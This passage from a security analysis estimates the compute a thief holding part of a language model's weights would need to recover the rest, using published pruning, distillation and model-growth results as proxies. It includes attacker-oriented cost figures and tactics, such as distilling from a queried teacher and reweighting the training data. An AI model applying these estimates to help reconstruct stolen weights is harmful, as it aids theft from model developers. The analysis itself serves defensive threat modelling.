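| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | 60% | 50 billion | INCITE-Base 3B, 800 billion tokens | 6% |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | 81% | 50 billion | TinyLlama 1.1B, 3 trillion tokens | 1.7% |
| Minitron 8B | 47% | 94 billion | Nemotron-3 8B, 3.8 trillion tokens | 2.5% |
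| Minitron 4B | 73% | 94 billion | Gemma 2 2.6B, 2 trillion tokens | 4.7% |

Xia and colleagues report saving 97% of the compute, using 1/32 of the budget of OpenLLaMA 3B, which was trained on a trillion tokens. Their full run of 50 billion tokens is 1/20 of that budget, so the pruned model presumably matched OpenLLaMA 3B before the run ended. At the speeds they report, producing the 2.7-billion-parameter model took about 2,900 GPU-hours, or about \$6,000 at \$2 an hour. Training on a trillion tokens at the same speed would cost about \$115,000.

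The comparison with INCITE is the best controlled of the four. Its developer trained it on the same RedPajama text, and Xia and colleagues copied its architecture for the pruned model. The pruned model averaged 56.7% over eleven tests, and INCITE averaged 54.7%. The comparison with Nemotron-3 is less fair because NVIDIA trained that older model on fewer and probably worse tokens than the 15B model that Minitron came from.

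The token ratios for NVIDIA's models also leave out the compute used to run the teacher. Running the teacher, Nemotron-4 15B, on every retraining token adds about 60% to the compute for the 8B model and more than doubles it for the 4B model. With the teacher included, Minitron 8B took about 4% of the compute that trained Nemotron-3 8B, at a cost of roughly \$11,000.

### How good the pruned models were

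Most of these models would not give a thief the original model's performance. Llama 2 7B averaged 64.6% on the eleven tests, eight points more than the better of its two pruned versions. On MMLU it scored 46.6%, while the pruned models scored 26.4% and 25.7%, about what guessing gives. The models trained from scratch for comparison also scored close to guessing, so the saving of 94% or more applies to producing a model without measurable MMLU ability.

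Minitron 8B came much closer to the original model. Its average distillation ratio works out at 96% on the nine tests that Muralidharan and colleagues ran on both models. It scored 63.8% on MMLU, compared with the original's 66.6%, and solved slightly more grade-school math problems than the original. The 4B model's ratio is 82%, with most of the loss in math and programming.

Both teams gave their larger and smaller models the same number of retraining tokens. Their experiments therefore show that, with a fixed amount of retraining, quality falls as more of the model is removed. A thief would need to know how much retraining it takes to reach a given quality as the missing share grows, which these experiments don't measure.

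### What the kept weights contributed

Muralidharan and colleagues trained several versions of a 4-billion-parameter model in an experiment that comes close to measuring how much the kept weights help beyond what a teacher model provides.

| Starting weights | Teacher | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 150 billion | 46.2% | 24.4% |
| Random | none | 400 billion | 48.2% | 26.2% |
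| Pruned from the 15B model | none | 150 billion | 50.9% | 24.6% |
| Pruned from the 15B model | 15B model | 100 billion | 51.0% | 37.8% |
| Pruned from Minitron 8B | 15B model | 100 billion | 52.0% | 42.5% |

Without a teacher, the pruned model scored higher on HellaSwag than a randomly initialized model trained on 400 billion tokens, so starting from the pruned weights helped more than 250 billion extra tokens of training. It gave no detectable benefit on MMLU. Adding the teacher raised the MMLU score by 13 points but barely raised the HellaSwag score.

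The table has no row for random weights with a teacher, so the MMLU gain could come from the teacher alone or from the teacher combined with the pruned weights. An attacker would need that row to choose between rebuilding and plain distillation. Muralidharan and colleagues intended the runs with and without a teacher to use equal compute, but the runs with a teacher used about 50% more once the teacher's own computation is counted. That difference is too small to explain the result, because a model started from random weights and trained without a teacher still scored close to guessing after nearly three times as many tokens.

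The final Minitron 4B scored 58.6% on MMLU after a similar number of tokens, 16 points more than the best result in this comparison. Muralidharan and colleagues made it from a later version of the 15B model and retrained it partly on data from that model's last training phase. The comparison used an earlier version and only the general pretraining mix. The choice of text and starting version therefore probably mattered about as much as the teacher did.

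Xia and colleagues also found that the mix of training text matters. Before the final run, they used the scaling-law formula to predict the loss a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama 2 would have reached on each kind of text, and compared their pruned model with those predictions. The pruned model did better than predicted on code and much worse on C4, a collection of web pages. When they shifted the mix toward the kinds of text where the model lagged, the share of C4 rose from 15% to 49%, and test scores improved. Damage to a model is uneven across subjects, so a thief who retrains on an ordinary mix wastes part of the compute on text that the model already handles well.

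### Fast early recovery, and a warning about starting loss

Muralidharan and colleagues also shrank the 15B model to around 8 billion parameters in several ways and retrained each version on just 1.8 billion tokens. They measured in nats how far each version's predictions were from the original's, where 0 means identical predictions.

| What they removed | Distance before retraining | Distance after |
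|---|---|---|
| MLP units and attention heads | 5.07 | 0.42 |
| Whole layers as well as MLP units, heads and vector dimensions | 5.35 | 0.38 |
| MLP units, heads and vector dimensions | 6.33 | 0.37 |
| 16 of the 32 layers | 8.35 | 0.49 |
| Everything (random weights) | 12.27 | 2.34 |

Training reversed the ranking of the versions in the first three rows, so a vendor who ranked them by the distillation difficulty score, which depends only on the loss before training, would have got the order exactly wrong. The score did identify the two extremes, the model with half its layers gone and the random one.

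The experiment in the fourth row resembles theft more closely than any other pruning experiment. An attacker who is missing some layers can train the shorter model formed by the remaining ones, as Muralidharan and colleagues did after removing half the layers. At the prices used earlier, their training run would cost about \$220, whereas training the original model on 8 trillion tokens would cost about \$1 million.

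The shorter model was still a poor substitute. The distance of 0.49 nats is more than twice the largest shortfall in the scaling-law conversion, and that shortfall corresponded to a model trained on 5% of the tokens or fewer. Part of the distance reflects missing capacity, which retraining would not restore.

Removing whole layers also did the most harm. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) found the same with Llama 3.1 8B cut to about 4 billion parameters, where the version with narrower layers was more accurate overall than the version with fewer layers. Thieves in a pipeline network lack whole layers, so the headline savings, which come from models that mostly became narrower, overstate what they would save.

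The teacher's internal vectors may also matter more to an attacker who lacks many layers. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend matching only the teacher's outputs when few layers have been removed, and matching its internal vectors as well when many have. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies the Minitron recipe to a Polish language model, repeats this advice and matches only outputs after a moderate cut. An attacker who lacks many layers and has only API access to the teacher would be limited to matching outputs, the weaker method in that case.

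### How pruning differs from theft

The developer of a pruned model chooses which parts to remove, and that choice still affects performance after further training. Xia and colleagues divided about 5 billion tokens between learning what to remove and training the pruned model. Using 1.6 billion tokens for the first step instead of 0.2 billion lowered the final perplexity from 7.46 to 7.08. A thief cannot choose which parts are missing, and a sensible defender would withhold the parts that a pruning method would keep.

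The table lists this and the other differences, with the direction in which each one pushes the estimated cost of recovery.

| Difference | Estimate for a thief |
|---|---|
| The developer removes the least important parts | too low |
| Every weight in the smaller model starts out trained, so $f$ for the target is 0 | too low |
| The target is a weaker model than the original | too low |
| NVIDIA had the complete model's full output distribution and its own training data | too low for a thief with only public text |
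| Most comparison models come from other developers or older recipes | too low |
| Xia and colleagues used no teacher | too high for a thief who can query the model |
| Both teams fixed a generous token budget and didn't look for the smallest one that would do | too high |

Judging by most of the entries, a retraining estimate of 2% to 6% is probably low for someone who wants the original model back. It could be about right for a thief who would accept a smaller, somewhat worse model and whose missing layers don't matter much.

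### Enlarging a smaller model

When a developer enlarges a trained model, the old weights supply part of the new one and training fills in the rest. This seems closer to partial theft than pruning does, because some weights are actually missing at the start.

Methods for enlarging a model differ in how they produce the new weights. According to *Reusing Pretrained Models by Multi-linear Operators for Efficient Training* (2023), bert2BERT expands the small model's matrices by a fixed rule, whereas LiGO learns a linear map from the small model's weights to the large one's. *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training* (2023), which introduced LiGO, tested both methods on BERT, an early Google language model that fills in missing words, and LiGO on DeiT, a transformer that classifies images.

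*Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) instead starts training with a small model and enlarges it in stages. It masks the new parts at first so that adding them doesn't change the model's output.

| Method and final model | Trained weights at the start | Reported saving | Cost relative to training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| bert2BERT, BERT | a smaller BERT | about 30% of compute | 70% |
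| LiGO, BERT | a smaller BERT | 40.7% of running time | 59% |
| LiGO, DeiT-B | DeiT-S, 26% of the final size | 55.4% of compute | 45% |
| Masked growth, BERT-base | none | 1.8 times faster | 56% |
| Masked growth, BERT-large | none | 2.2 times faster | 45% |
| Masked growth, GPT-2 | none | 1.4 times faster | 71% |

Only the DeiT row allows a comparison between compute and the fraction of weights withheld. With 74% of the final parameters missing, training took 45% of the compute needed from scratch, well below the 74% that a proportional relationship would give. This result comes from a single image model. The 45% excludes the compute used to train DeiT-S, and a thief likewise wouldn't have to supply the compute for the victim's training run.

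The masked-growth rows are weaker evidence about the value of held weights. A run that begins small uses less compute partly because each early step involves fewer parameters, and it would do so even if the early weights were of little use later.

Enlarging a model took about ten times as large a share of a full training run as pruning did, although both started with a similar share of trained weights. DeiT-B began with 26% of its final size, and Minitron 4B kept 27% of its original. One reason is that the full runs used for comparison were longer for pruning. BERT and GPT-2 trained on a few billion tokens of text at most, repeated several times in BERT's case, while the comparison models for pruning trained on 800 billion or more. Both pruned families needed between 50 and 94 billion tokens regardless of how many weights were removed, which is a smaller share of a longer run.

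The other reason is what the trained weights contain. Minitron's weights came from a model that had already learned more than the smaller model could hold. DeiT-S had learned less than DeiT-B was supposed to learn, so the new weights had to add abilities that the network had never had. A thief's case is between the two. The weights the thief has come from a model with exactly the abilities the thief wants, but an unknown share of those abilities is in the missing part.

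Enlargement overestimates the compute a thief would need, both on that point and because a thief may be able to query a teacher that already performs at the target level, while a developer enlarging a model has none. It underestimates the compute in two other respects. The enlarged model usually works from the first step, whereas a stolen fragment with a random layer in it produces nonsense, and the developer puts the new weights wherever they are easiest to train. It isn't clear which of these effects is larger, so the 45% to 71% can't serve as an upper bound. The 60% that Long and colleagues measured for mismatched layers falls inside that range, but probably by coincidence, since their attacker had no missing layers.

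### Adding layers to current language models

Developers mostly enlarge newer language models by adding layers. *SOLAR 10.7B* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), from the South Korean company Upstage, introduced a simple way to do this. As *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) describes it, the method for a 32-layer model is to copy the bottom 24 layers, put a copy of the top 24 on them, and train all 48. The middle 16 layers then appear twice, and the order is wrong only at the join, where the second copy of the ninth layer receives vectors from the 24th layer instead of the eighth.

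*XMainframe* (2024) used the same procedure to expand a 30-layer model for programming to 48 layers. It notes that such a model performs worse than the original at first but recovers quickly, which it attributes to the stacking method confining the mismatch to one part of the model. The mismatched layers of Long and colleagues, by contrast, started out no better than random weights. An attacker whose layers all come from the same point in training, but with some layers missing in between, would face the milder of these two problems.

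LLaMA Pro, another method in the 2025 comparison, inserts copies of existing layers at intervals, sets them to have no effect at first, and trains only the new layers. This is similar to an attacker freezing the weights they hold and training the rest, except that LLaMA Pro starts with a fully working model.

The 2025 comparison enlarged Llama 3.1 8B from 32 to 48 layers and Llama 3.2 1B from 16 to 24, so about 70% of each larger model was already trained at the start. The baselines it describes also began with trained weights, so they don't show how much compute or data training from scratch would have taken. Kim and colleagues likewise present their method as a simple way to get a better model out of a smaller one, and their main results are scores rather than savings in compute or data.

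The most recent example suggests that developers don't always reuse weights to shorten training. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that began with the compatible core of its predecessor's weights and then trained on about 12 trillion tokens, roughly six times as many as Llama 2. Its developers wanted a better model than its predecessor, so they had no reason to stop when it caught up. The length of that run therefore doesn't indicate how long a thief would need to train, and the report gives no measurement of how many tokens the transplanted weights saved.
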